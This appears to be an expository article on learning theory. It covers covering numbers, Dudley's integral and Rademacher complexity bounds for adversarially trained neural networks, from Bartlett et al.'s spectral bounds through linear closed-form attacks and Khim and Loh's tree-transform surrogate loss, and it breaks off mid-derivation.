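# Covering numbers of adversarial function classes: weight-space and perturbation-set bounds on robust generalisation

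## Robust generalisation and the idea of a covering number

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly. In the usual case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly misclassifies the altered copy, often with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues first found this effect in image classification, as Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett recount in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018), and researchers have since found similar failures in other areas.

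Adversarial training is the defence that Yin and colleagues judged most effective at the time. The learner searches for the worst altered version of each training image and fits the model to that version instead of the original. This works on the training images but much less well on new ones. A ResNet, a standard image network, reached about 96% accuracy on perturbed training images from the CIFAR-10 collection and 47% on perturbed test images. Learning theorists want to know how large such a gap can be and which properties of the network control it. One approach is to count how many functions are needed to approximate every function that training could have produced.

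### The adversarial loss and the gap

A data point is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and y is a label. We call d the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. A feedforward neural network f passes x through L layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function. The network's depth is L, and its width m is the size of its largest layer. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how poorly the output matches the label, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

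The attacker may replace x with any member of a perturbation set B(x). The common choice is the set of all points within distance ε of x in some ℓp norm, where ε is called the attack radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate may change by up to ε, independently of the others. In the ℓ2 norm, the whole change has Euclidean length at most ε. Experiments on images often use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

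The adversarial loss is the largest loss the attacker can cause:

ℓ̃(f(x), y) = max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y).

The worst x′ depends on f, so two networks with slightly different weights can have quite different worst inputs near the same x. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from that dependence. (In practice nobody computes the maximum exactly for a deep network. Attack algorithms climb the loss in small steps and return an approximate answer, whereas the theory concerns the true maximum.)

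Suppose the n training points are drawn independently from the same distribution as new data. The robust generalisation gap of f is its expected adversarial loss on a new point minus its average adversarial loss on the n training points. A network can have a small gap without being robust. For example, one that fails on every perturbed training image has no gap, because its loss cannot be any higher on new points.

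If f were fixed before seeing any data, the training average would be a mean of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, so the gap would typically be of order 1/√n. But training selects f using the sample, so f tends to do better on those particular points than on new ones. The standard remedy is to prove that the gap is small simultaneously for every network that training could have returned. Let H be the set of ordinary loss functions (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) obtained by letting the weights range over all allowed values, usually those that keep each weight matrix below some size limit. Replacing ℓ by ℓ̃ gives the adversarial function class, H̃.

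### Covers, covering numbers and metric entropy

H̃ is infinite, but many of its members hardly differ. A cover at resolution τ is a finite set of functions with a member within distance τ of every function in the class. The covering number N(τ) is the size of the smallest such set, and the metric entropy is its natural logarithm, ln N(τ). Distance here means the root-mean-square difference over the training sample:

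‖h − g‖ = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − g(xᵢ, yᵢ))² ).

Two functions that agree on the n training points therefore count as the same function, even if they differ elsewhere. Some papers omit the factor 1/n. Omitting it multiplies every distance by √n, so comparing two bounds requires knowing which convention each one uses.

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest example. The functions are x ↦ wx for a single real variable x, with |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B. (This B is a bound on the input size and is unrelated to the set B(x).) The outputs for two weights w and v differ by |w − v|·|x|, which is at most |w − v|·B, so weights within τ/B of each other give outputs within τ. A grid on the interval from −M to M with neighbouring points 2τ/B apart is therefore fine enough, because every w is within τ/B of a grid point. The grid needs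 about 2M ÷ (2τ/B) = MB/τ points. With M = 2, B = 5 and τ = 0.1, 100 functions are enough to approximate every function in the class to within 0.1.

In this example, a grid on the weight gave a cover of the functions, because changing the weight changes the function by at most B times as much. A network has many weights, so the same argument requires counting grid points in many dimensions. By the volume bound, a ball of radius R in D dimensions, in any norm, has a τ-cover of at most (3R/τ)^D points when τ is at most R and distances are measured in the same norm.

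Rinaldo and Choe give a short proof in *Advanced Statistical Theory I* (2016). We choose points in the ball one after another, each more than τ away from all the earlier ones, until no further point fits. The chosen points form a cover, because any point farther than τ from all of them could still have been added. We then draw a ball of radius τ/2 around each chosen point. These small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius R + τ/2. Volume in D dimensions scales as the D-th power of the radius, so the number of small balls is at most (R + τ/2)^D ÷ (τ/2)^D = (1 + 2R/τ)^D, which is at most (3R/τ)^D when τ ≤ R. Comparing volumes in the other direction shows that any cover needs at least (R/τ)^D points, so no choice of cover can avoid the exponent D.

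These counts are enormous. The entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix make D = 1,000,000, and at resolution τ = R/100 the volume bound is 300^1,000,000, a number of nearly two and a half million digits. Taking the logarithm brings the exponent down in front:

ln (3R/τ)^D = D · ln(3R/τ).

The entropy in the example is then at most about 5.7 million. A grid ten times finer raises this bound to about 8 million, while doubling both sides of the matrix quadruples D and the bound with it. It is therefore much more sensitive to dimension than to resolution. Vershynin explains in *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) that the metric entropy, with the logarithm taken to base 2, is the number of bits needed to specify a point of the set to accuracy τ, up to a factor of two in the resolution. A point in D dimensions has D coordinates, so one should expect the number of bits to be proportional to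 D.

### From the count to the gap

The link between covers and generalisation runs through a quantity called Rademacher complexity. Toss a fair coin for each training point and let σᵢ be +1 or −1 accordingly. Then look for the function in the class whose values on the sample line up best with these random signs, and average the result over the coin tosses:

Rad(H) = E over σ of [ sup over h in H of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) ].

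A class with one member has complexity zero, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample has complexity ½, because for any draw of the signs, some function equals 1 exactly where the sign is +1. High complexity means that the class can fit noise. Adversarial Rademacher complexity, or ARC, is the same quantity for the adversarial function class, Rad(H̃). Yin and colleagues introduced it in 2018, at the same time as Khim and Loh.

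ARC matters because of the following theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every network f in the class satisfies

robust generalisation gap of f ≤ 2 · Rad(H̃) + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The classical theorem for ordinary losses applies unchanged, because the adversarial loss is also a bounded function of (x, y). The second term covers the chance of an unlucky sample and is small, about 0.02 with 50,000 training points and δ = 0.01. The rest of the bound depends on ARC. If the class can fit every pattern of noise, twice the ARC is 1, and the bound does not rule out any gap.

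Yin and colleagues point out that Rademacher complexity matches, up to constants, the largest generalisation gap in the class, so little is lost by bounding the complexity instead of the gap. However, we cannot tell from a bound of this type whether the trained network's gap is anywhere near the largest one.

Covers are used in computing ARC. For a finite class of N functions with values between −1 and 1, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by √(2 ln N / n). The bound depends on the logarithm of N because each function has only a tiny chance of correlating strongly with random signs, so N has to grow exponentially before some function is likely to do so. With n = 50,000, the bound is 0.014 for a hundred functions and 0.019 for ten thousand.

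For an infinite class, one can replace each function by its nearest neighbour in a cover. This adds at most τ to the complexity, so the complexity is at most τ + √(2 ln N(τ) / n) for any τ, as Ma, Lin and Wang show in their notes *Machine Learning Theory* (2021). The bound is valid but loose, because it uses the full size of a fine cover even though most of the corrections that cover makes to a coarser one are small.

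Dudley's integral avoids the waste by using covers at many resolutions together. Take covers at resolutions r, r/2, r/4 and so on, where r is the largest root-mean-square size of any function in the class. For each function h, move from its neighbour in a coarse cover to its neighbour in the next finer one, and keep going. Every step is about as short as the current resolution, so Massart's lemma charges it only in proportion to that length. Adding up the steps gives

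Rad(H̃) ≤ inf over α ≥ 0 of [ 4α + (12/√n) · ∫ from α to r of √(ln N(τ)) dτ ].

The cut-off α is the resolution at which one stops refining and accepts the remaining error. Published versions of Dudley's bound differ slightly in their constants. For the one-dimensional class, a direct calculation bounds the Rademacher complexity by MB/√n. Using the MB/τ grid in Dudley's integral gives a bound with the same dependence on M, B and n, but larger by a constant factor between ten and fifteen.

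The resulting bound depends on how fast the entropy grows as τ shrinks, and most work on neural networks involves one of two growth rates. We consider functions of size at most 1.

If the entropy is D·ln(1/τ), the form that the volume bound produces, one can set α = 0 and obtain a complexity of order √(D/n), because the integral of √(ln(1/τ)) from 0 to 1 is finite (√π/2, or about 0.89). If D is the number of weights in a network, the bound becomes useless once there are more weights than training points. With a million weights and 50,000 points, √(D/n) is about 4.5, but a gap between losses in [0, 1] cannot exceed 1.

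Suppose instead that the entropy is R²/τ², where R now stands for some combination of the sizes of the weights and the data. (Maurey's lemma, which approximates a point by an average of a few fixed ones, yields entropies of this form.) The square root is R/τ, and its integral from α to 1 is R·ln(1/α). This blows up as α goes to zero, so the cut-off is needed. Setting α = 1/√n gives

Rad(H̃) ≤ (4 + 6R·ln n) / √n,

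which is of order R·log(n)/√n. No dimension appears, apart from whatever is hidden in R. For n = 50,000 the factor ln(n)/√n is about 0.05, so, leaving constants aside, a bound of this kind has something to say about a network with a million weights as long as R stays below about 20. The gain from using many resolutions is large here, because a single cover would have given a rate of only n^(−1/4). The *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound*, which proves the version of the integral with a cut-off, prints a slightly better rate for this case, √(log n / n), but that looks like a slip, since the integral itself gives log(n)/√n.

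If the entropy grows faster than 1/τ², the 1/√n rate is lost. For entropy that grows like 1/τ^p with p above 2, the same note derives a complexity of order n^(−1/p). A useful cover therefore has to exploit the way the network is built. Knowing only that the network is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, gives too slow a rate. Rinaldo and Choe give the entropy of Lipschitz functions on a d-dimensional cube as growing like 1/τ^d. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the rate would be n^(−1/3072), and 50,000 training points would shrink the bound by less than half a per cent.

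The hard step is finding the entropy of H̃, and the steps after it are routine. For the one-dimensional class, it is still easy to find. If the attacker may move x by up to ε and wants the output wx as low as possible, the best move is to shift x by ε against the sign of w, so the worst-case output is given by the formula wx − ε|w|. Changing w to v now changes the output by at most |w − v|·(B + ε), and the grid needs M(B + ε)/τ points, as Xiao and colleagues also find. In the earlier numerical example, an attack radius of 0.5 raises the count from 100 to 110. For a deep network, the worst input has no known closed form, and it changes whenever any weight in any layer changes. The central problem in *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is therefore how large the covering number is for a class in which every function contains a maximum over inputs.

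## Covering a network class on fixed data, and why an attacker breaks the argument (2017–2018)

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved an entropy bound for deep network classes without an attacker. The bound has the form R²/τ², and width and input dimension appear explicitly only inside a logarithm. Work on the adversarial class uses this result as its benchmark, and in 2024 Xiao and colleagues still called it the tightest bound of its kind in *Bridging the Gap*. The proof covers the outputs of a single layer, chains these covers through the network, and then applies Dudley's integral. With an attacker, Dudley's integral still applies, but the covering and chaining steps fail.

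### Maurey's lemma and the outputs of one layer

The n training inputs form the columns of a d by n matrix X. A layer of m neurons multiplies X by an m by d weight matrix W, so its outputs on the whole sample form the matrix WX. We want to cover all possible products WX. A grid on the entries of W would do this, but its entropy would be proportional to the number of entries, dm. Maurey's lemma gives a much smaller cover by treating WX as a weighted sum of matrices from a fixed list.

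Suppose U = c₁V₁ + … + c_N·V_N, where the coefficients are non-negative and add up to a, and every Vᵢ has length at most b. Then for any positive whole number k, we can pick k of the Vᵢ, with repeats allowed, so that a times their average is within ab/√k of U.

To prove this, we draw one of the V's at random, choosing Vᵢ with probability cᵢ/a, and multiply it by a. The expected result is Σ (cᵢ/a)·a·Vᵢ = U. Since the result has length at most ab, its expected squared distance from U is at most a²b². The errors of independent draws are uncorrelated, so averaging k draws reduces this bound to a²b²/k. At least one outcome must have a squared distance no larger than the expectation, and that outcome is the required selection. The error bound does not depend on N, the length of the list.

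To apply the lemma to a layer, let the entrywise ℓ1 norm of W, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, be at most a. Let Eᵢⱼ be the m by d matrix with a 1 in row i and column j and zeros elsewhere. Then

WX = Σ Wᵢⱼ·EᵢⱼX, summed over all i and j.

The matrix EᵢⱼX has row j of X (the values of input coordinate j across the n examples) as its row i, and is zero otherwise. If every row of X has Euclidean length at most b, so does every EᵢⱼX. Negative weights require −EᵢⱼX as well, which makes a list of 2dm matrices. (If the absolute weights add up to less than a, equal amounts of EᵢⱼX and −EᵢⱼX can fill the shortfall without changing the sum.) Taking k = a²b²/τ², rounded up, brings the error down to τ. There are at most (2dm)^k selections, so

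ln N(τ) ≤ ⌈a²b²/τ²⌉ · ln(2dm).

Distance here is the Frobenius norm, the root of the summed squared entries, so τ is √n times the root-mean-square resolution used earlier.

Each member of the cover has the form ŴX, where Ŵ has at most k nonzero entries. So on the sample, every W that meets the ℓ1 limit acts almost like a sparse matrix. The value of k depends on the norms and the resolution. The size of the matrix matters only for specifying which entries are nonzero, and each choice among the 2dm signed positions adds ln(2dm) to the bound on the log covering number.

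For CIFAR-10 inputs and 1,000 neurons, dm is about 3.07 million and ln(2dm) is about 15.6. With ab/τ = 100, Maurey's lemma bounds the entropy by about 156,000, and the volume bound for the same ℓ1 ball of weights is 17.5 million. Doubling the number of neurons adds about 7,000 to Maurey's bound but doubles the volume bound. As τ shrinks, Maurey's bound grows like 1/τ² and the volume bound grows only logarithmically, so the volume bound becomes the smaller of the two at very fine resolutions, in this example once ab/τ exceeds about 1,270.

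Limiting the Frobenius norm of W would be less restrictive than limiting its ℓ1 norm. However, Bartlett and colleagues note that the same technique then gives a bound with an extra dimension factor, even when X is the identity matrix.

### Chaining the layers

We assume that the network's activation function φ satisfies φ(0) = 0 and never increases the distance between two points, as is true of the ReLU, max{0, z}. Let sᵢ be the upper bound on the spectral norm of the i-th weight matrix (the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector), and let aᵢ be the upper bound on the matrix's ℓ1 norm.

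The construction starts with a cover of the first-layer outputs W₁X at resolution τ₁. Applying φ to one member of this cover, F̂₁, gives a fixed matrix φ(F̂₁), which can serve as the data for the second layer. Maurey's lemma then provides a cover of the products W₂φ(F̂₁) at resolution τ₂. This is repeated for every member of the first cover, and the pooled results are used to cover the third layer in the same way. The final cover's size is at most the product of the largest cover sizes at each layer, so the entropies (log cover sizes) add up.

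Some error passes from each layer to the next. Let Δᵢ be the distance between the true output of layer i and the matrix that stands in for it. The next weight matrix stretches this distance by at most sᵢ₊₁, and replacing the result by a cover member adds at most τᵢ₊₁:

Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ sᵢ₊₁·Δᵢ + τᵢ₊₁.

An error at layer i can therefore grow by up to the product of the later layers' spectral limits before it reaches the output. The earlier layers can also enlarge the data. The input to layer i has Frobenius norm at most ‖X‖_F·s₁⋯sᵢ₋₁, and this bound replaces b in Maurey's lemma.

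We can still choose how to divide the permitted error τ among the layers. If layer i accounts for a fraction θᵢ of it, and m is at least d, the total entropy is at most

(‖X‖_F²·ln(2m²)/τ²) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)²/θᵢ².

The sum is smallest when θᵢ is proportional to (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3). Layers with a large ℓ1 norm for their spectral norm get a larger share of the error, and the bound becomes

ln N(τ) ≤ (‖X‖_F²·ln(2m²)/τ²) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )³.

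(A sparse matrix from Maurey's lemma may exceed the spectral limit. Replacing it by a nearby permitted matrix at most doubles the resolution, which costs a constant factor.)

Older covering proofs put a grid on all the weights, so their entropy bounds included the number of parameters as a factor. The tree avoids this factor because it only has to approximate what each layer does to n particular inputs. Those inputs must be fixed before the construction starts.

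### The ℓ1 version and the (2,1) version

The bound above comes from the first version of the 2017 paper. The final version replaces the ℓ1 norm of W with the (2,1) norm of Wᵀ, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its columns. Each column of Wᵀ holds the weights entering one neuron.

Only the one-layer step changes. We divide each row j of X by its length rⱼ, so that every matrix in the list has length 1, and move rⱼ into the coefficient, which becomes |Wᵢⱼ|·rⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the coefficients for neuron i add up to at most the length of its weight vector times ‖X‖_F. Summing over neurons bounds the total by ‖Wᵀ‖₂,₁·‖X‖_F, and Maurey's lemma gives the same entropy formula as before, with the (2,1) norm as a and ‖X‖_F as b.

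The (2,1) norm is never larger than the ℓ1 norm and can be smaller by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs to the layer. The gap is large for dense matrices, although Xiao and colleagues call the two norms close. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/1,000 has a spectral norm of about 2, a (2,1) norm of about 1,000 and an ℓ1 norm of about 25,000.

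The smaller (2,1) norm gives a cover that depends on the data. In the ℓ1 version, every sparse matrix Ŵ is a sum of k terms ±(a/k)·Eᵢⱼ. The same collection of these matrices works for any X whose rows have length at most b, although the best Ŵ for a given W may change with X. In the (2,1) version, the entries in column j of Ŵ include a factor 1/rⱼ, so a different X needs a different collection. This is harmless when X is the fixed training data, but it matters once an attacker can alter X, which is why *Bridging the Gap* goes back to the ℓ1 norm.

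Dudley's integral turns either version into a bound on Rademacher complexity. For networks F with a single real output, Yin and colleagues restate the (2,1) version as

Rad(F) ≤ 4/n^(3/2) + (26·ln(n)·ln(2m)/n) · ‖X‖_F · (s₁⋯s_L) · ( Σᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where aᵢ now limits the (2,1) norm. If no input is longer than B, then ‖X‖_F is at most B√n and the bound shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithms.

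For multiclass classification, Bartlett and colleagues use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They bound the error rate on new data by the fraction of training points with margin at most γ, plus a complexity term of the form above divided by γ, plus a small term for the chance of an unrepresentative training sample. They cover the whole vector of scores, so the bound has no separate factor for the number of classes.

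Width can still enter the bound through the norms. Xiao and colleagues (2026) note that the last factor in the (2,1) version lies anywhere between L^(3/2) and L^(3/2)·m. Identity weight matrices, with spectral norm 1 and (2,1) norm m, reach the upper end. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this case by measuring Wᵢ − Mᵢ instead of Wᵢ, where Mᵢ is any reference matrix chosen in advance. This works because adding a fixed matrix to every member of a cover does not change the cover's size. For residual networks, whose layers make corrections to an identity map, Mᵢ can be the identity. The description "logarithmic in width" therefore holds for networks whose norm ratios stay bounded as they grow, and a trained network may not be one of them.

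The same paper gives a lower bound of order (s₁⋯s_L)·‖X‖_F/n, so the product of spectral norms cannot be removed from the upper bound, though the sum of norm ratios may be an artefact of the proof.

Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare networks rather than to compute a guaranteed error rate. They trained AlexNet, an image-classification network, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and again with random ones, and the raw margins were similar. After they divided the margins by the complexity term, the random-label network had clearly smaller ones. The weights kept growing during training, but the distribution of normalised margins stabilised. This supports the combination of norms and margin as a measure of difficulty. It is weaker evidence about the size of the bound, since rescaling every margin by the same constant would not change the comparison.

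### Why the cover fails when the inputs move

Margins were already visibly connected to perturbed inputs. Bartlett and colleagues added uniform noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, which changed the predicted label on 5.86% of them, against 0.04% for images with high margins. They asked whether their bounds might lead to a defence against adversarial examples.

Random noise is the easy case because it can be drawn independently of the network. An attacker instead picks the worst input x*(f) for the network f. Let X* be the matrix of worst inputs for the whole sample. If X* were the same for every network, the 2017 proof would still work with X* in place of X, and the only change to the bound would be a somewhat larger Frobenius norm.

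A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show what goes wrong. Let

f(x) = −(1 − t)·φ(x) − (1 + t)·φ(−x),

where φ is the ReLU. This equals −|x| + t·x. Suppose the training input is 0, the attack radius is 0.5, and the attacker wants the output as low as possible. For t = 0.01 the worst input is −0.5, and for t = −0.01 it is +0.5. A change of 0.02 in each output weight has sent the worst input from one end of the perturbation set to the other. The first-layer weights are 1 and −1 in both networks, yet the hidden neurons output (0, 0.5) in one case and (0.5, 0) in the other.

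The one-layer cover already fails when the data X* depend on the weights W. Maurey's lemma approximates WX* by an average of k matrices of the form ±EᵢⱼX*, and there are still only (2dm)^k ways to select them. But each selection now gives a different matrix for every X*, so a finite number of selections no longer guarantees a finite number of matrices. *Bridging the Gap* identifies the product WX*, where both factors depend on the weights, as the first difficulty in adapting the 2017 proof.

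Applying the lemma separately to every perturbed data set X′ gives a cover of the stated size for each set of products WX′. However, the adversarial class evaluates different networks at different X′. There are infinitely many X′, so bounding the size of each cover does not bound their combined size.

The layer-by-layer construction also fails. It covers the first layer's outputs before the second layer's weights are chosen. In the example, the output weights determine which first-layer output occurs, so covering the first layer would require the later layers' weights. The same holds at every depth, since x*(f) depends on all L weight matrices.

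Xiao and colleagues add a further difficulty, which concerns the comparison of two networks. The inequality for Δᵢ compares a network f with its stand-in f̂ on the same inputs. Under attack, the quantities to compare are f(x*(f)) and f̂(x*(f̂)), at two different points. The natural move is to split the difference:

|f(x*(f)) − f̂(x*(f̂))| ≤ |f(x*(f)) − f̂(x*(f))| + |f̂(x*(f)) − f̂(x*(f̂))|.

The first term on the right compares two networks at the same point, so a finer cover makes it smaller. The second term compares one network at two points, which can be as far as 2ε apart. It is at most the network's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the points. This bound is about 1.01 in the example, and a finer cover does not reduce it.

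The true difference in the example is zero, since both networks have a worst-case output of −0.505. Two functions that are close everywhere have nearly equal minima, even if they reach them at distant points. The comparison can therefore be repaired with the intermediate adversarial example, a technique from 2022. This does not solve the problem of covering a product whose data are not fixed.

### Layer peeling

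Covering is not the only way to bound the complexity of a deep network. Layer peeling works with Rademacher complexity directly and removes one layer at a time. Write the network as f(x) = W_L·φ(g(x)), where g consists of the first L − 1 layers, and let Mᵢ now be a limit on the Frobenius norm of the i-th weight matrix. The last weight matrix comes out of the random-sign sum as a factor M_L, and a contraction inequality removes φ at the cost of a factor 2:

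Rad(L layers) ≤ 2·M_L·Rad(L − 1 layers).

Repeating this step eventually leaves a linear class, whose complexity is at most of order B·M₁/√n. The resulting bound is of order B·2^L·M₁⋯M_L/√n. Neyshabur and colleagues obtained this bound in 2015, and Golowich and colleagues reduced the factor 2^L to √L in 2018 by peeling inside a logarithm, as Xiao and colleagues recount.

Neither bound has an explicit width factor, but both depend on products of Frobenius norms, and a Frobenius norm can be √m times the spectral norm. For the Gaussian matrix above, the Frobenius norm is about 32 and the spectral norm about 2, so with several such layers the product soon exceeds the 2017 bound. Which of the bounds is tightest depends on the weights.

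Peeling also requires fixed inputs. After one step under attack, the sum contains σᵢ·g(xᵢ*(f)), with each input chosen against the full network f. To continue, the recursion requires σᵢ·g(xᵢ*(g)), with each input chosen against the shorter network g. Even if g has a single output and its attacker maximises that output, neither expression always bounds the other, because switching to the worst input for g can only raise a term with σᵢ = +1 and can only lower one with σᵢ = −1.

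With a whole hidden layer, "the worst input for g" is not well defined. In the two-neuron example, φ(x) is largest at 0.5 and φ(−x) at −0.5, so no single input is worst for both neurons.

In 2018, Yin and colleagues and, independently, Khim and Loh tried to extend the standard theory to attacked networks. Both groups bounded the complexity of linear classifiers under the true adversarial loss. For networks, the maximum over inputs in that loss was an obstacle, so they used surrogate losses that upper-bound the adversarial loss and contain no such maximum.

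## Linear models, surrogate losses and two-layer networks (2018–2020)

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best perturbation has a simple formula. Substituting this formula removes the maximum from the adversarial loss, which avoids the difficulty of covering a class whose worst-case inputs change with the weights. Yin and colleagues started from this case, as did Khim and Loh in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (2018). Both groups used surrogate losses for networks, but in 2020 a third group bounded the complexity of the true adversarial loss for networks with one hidden layer.

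### The closed-form attack

Let f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of f(x). The margin y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct. We assume the loss never rises as the margin grows, so the attacker tries to make the margin as small as possible.

An attacker who adds s to the input changes the margin by y·⟨w, s⟩. Suppose that ‖s‖_r, the ℓr norm of the change, may be at most ε. Hölder's inequality bounds |⟨w, s⟩| by ‖w‖_r*·‖s‖_r, where the dual exponent r* satisfies 1/r + 1/r* = 1. Some s of norm ε attains this bound with whichever sign the attacker needs. Hence

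min over x′ in B(x) of y·⟨w, x′⟩ = y·⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_r*.

An ℓ∞ attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 attacker moves the input a distance ε along the weight vector w or against it, depending on the label. An ℓ1 attacker changes only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, shifting it by ε.

The penalty ε‖w‖_r* depends on the weights but not on x or y, so it reduces the margin of every training point by the same amount. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own penalty. Yin and colleagues show that under an ℓ∞ attack, the margin of class k over class j falls by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and the smallest resulting margin determines the loss.

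### Where the dimension factor comes from

Khim and Loh require both ‖w‖₂ ≤ M₂ and ‖w‖_r* ≤ M*. If every input has length at most B, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at most M₂B/√n + εM*/(2√n). The dimension d does not appear in this bound, but M* may have to grow with it. Yin and colleagues made the dependence on d explicit for ℓ∞ attacks, and *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) did so for every pair of norms.

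Suppose the only limit on the weights is ‖w‖_p ≤ W. The attacker's gain depends on the largest value that ‖w‖_r* can take when ‖w‖_p ≤ 1. Call this value κ. It equals

κ = max(1, d^(1 − 1/p − 1/r)).

If p ≤ r*, the ℓr* norm of a vector never exceeds its ℓp norm, and the two are equal for a vector with one nonzero entry, so κ = 1. If p > r*, spread-out weights help the attacker. The vector with d equal entries of d^(−1/p) has ℓp norm 1 and ℓr* norm d^(1/r* − 1/p), which is the power of d in the formula. By Hölder's inequality, no vector with ℓp norm 1 has a larger ℓr* norm.

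Let F be the linear class and F̃ the class of its worst-case margins. Awasthi and colleagues prove that

max( Rad(F), εWκ/(2√(2n)) ) ≤ Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εWκ/(2√n).

The upper bound is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times the lower one.

For the proof, let u = (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ. The closed form gives

Rad(F̃) = E over σ of sup over w of [ ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖_r* ].

Taking the supremum of each term separately can only increase the total. The first term gives Rad(F). The second term is largest at w = 0 when v is positive, and at a vector with ‖w‖_r* = Wκ when v is negative. The expectation of its supremum is therefore εWκ·E|v|/2, and E|v| lies between 1/√(2n) and 1/√n.

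The lower bound uses symmetry. Replacing w by −w flips the sign of ⟨w, u⟩, and replacing every σᵢ by −σᵢ flips the signs of both terms. Neither replacement changes the expectation, so all four combinations of signs give the same value. We average two versions whose attack terms have opposite signs. The average of their suprema is at least the supremum of their average, in which the attack terms cancel, so the expectation is at least Rad(F). Averaging two versions whose data terms cancel shows that the expectation is also at least the expected supremum of εv‖w‖_r*, which is the other half of the lower bound.

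A loss whose slope never exceeds 1 cannot increase the complexity, so the upper bound for the worst-case margins also holds for the adversarial losses. The lower bound may not, because a loss that is flat over most of the range of margins could hide the attack's effect.

| Attack norm | Loss of margin | κ for ℓ1 weight limit | κ for ℓ2 weight limit | κ for ℓ∞ weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε × largest absolute weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
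| ℓ2 | ε × Euclidean norm of w | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ | ε × sum of absolute weights | 1 | √d | d |

The factor appears when the limit on the weights allows vectors that the attacker's norm makes expensive. Take an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 with equal entries has an ℓ1 norm of √d ≈ 55, and the attacker can lower its margin by 1.74. If the ℓ1 norm is at most 1, the attacker can lower the margin by at most 0.031. Because of the lower bound, no cleverer proof can remove the √d for the worst-case margins of this ℓ2-limited class. (Yin and colleagues carry the same √d over to deep networks, since these can imitate linear functions.)

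Awasthi and colleagues recommend regularising with an ℓp norm where p ≤ r*, which for ℓ∞ attacks means p = 1. However, an ℓ1 limit of 1 excludes most of the vectors that an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows. If the best classifier uses all pixels about equally, the ℓ1 limit must be about √d to include it, and the advantage disappears. An ℓ1 limit therefore helps when a classifier that relies on few pixels fits the data well.

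The √d in the attack term can also matter less than it seems. An image whose pixel values are all near 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28, so with W = 1 and n = 50,000 the ordinary complexity is at most about 0.12, and the attack adds at most 0.004. The image's length also grows like √d, so the ratio of the two terms stays the same at higher resolutions. The attack term can dominate as d grows only if the length of the inputs grows more slowly than √d.

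Yin and colleagues tested the linear theory on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers adversarially on random samples of 1,000 images, and a stronger ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced the robust generalisation gap. They then compared images of 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, rescaled so that each image kept its Euclidean length, and the gap grew with the number of pixels. To make the largest version, they replaced each pixel with four pixels of half its value. A linear classifier that gives each of the four copies half the original weight keeps its outputs and Euclidean norm, but its ℓ1 norm doubles. Enlarging the images this way is therefore equivalent to doubling ε on the originals, as expected from a penalty proportional to ε√d.

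### Three surrogate losses

The closed form for linear models no longer holds with a hidden layer, because different neurons can have different worst inputs. Khim and Loh's tree transform avoids this problem by giving the attacker more power. The attacker can perturb the input separately for each path through the network, where a path runs from the input through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each has four such paths, and a network with L layers, including the output layer, and hidden width m has m^(L−1).

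If the attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each path through the network, the maximum over perturbations can be taken at the first layer, where each neuron's input is a linear function of x. The activation function is nondecreasing, so the signs of the later weights along the path determine whether the best attack raises or lowers this input. Either way, it shifts the input by ε times the dual norm of the neuron's weights. The transformed network contains no maximum, and its loss is at least the adversarial loss.

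It can be much larger. In the earlier two-neuron example, f(x) = −(1 − t)·φ(x) − (1 + t)·φ(−x) with t = 0.01, the true worst-case output was −0.505. The tree transform sends +0.5 to the first neuron and −0.5 to the second, which makes both fully active and gives an output of −1.

Since the training inputs are now fixed, layer peeling works again. Let cᵢ limit the sum of absolute weights entering any neuron in layer i, let M₁ limit the Frobenius norm of the first weight matrix, and let q₁ limit the ℓr* norm of each first-layer neuron's weights. Khim and Loh bound the complexity of the transformed class by

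c₂⋯c_L·(M₁B + q₁ε)·(1 + √(2(L − 1)·ln 2)) / √n.

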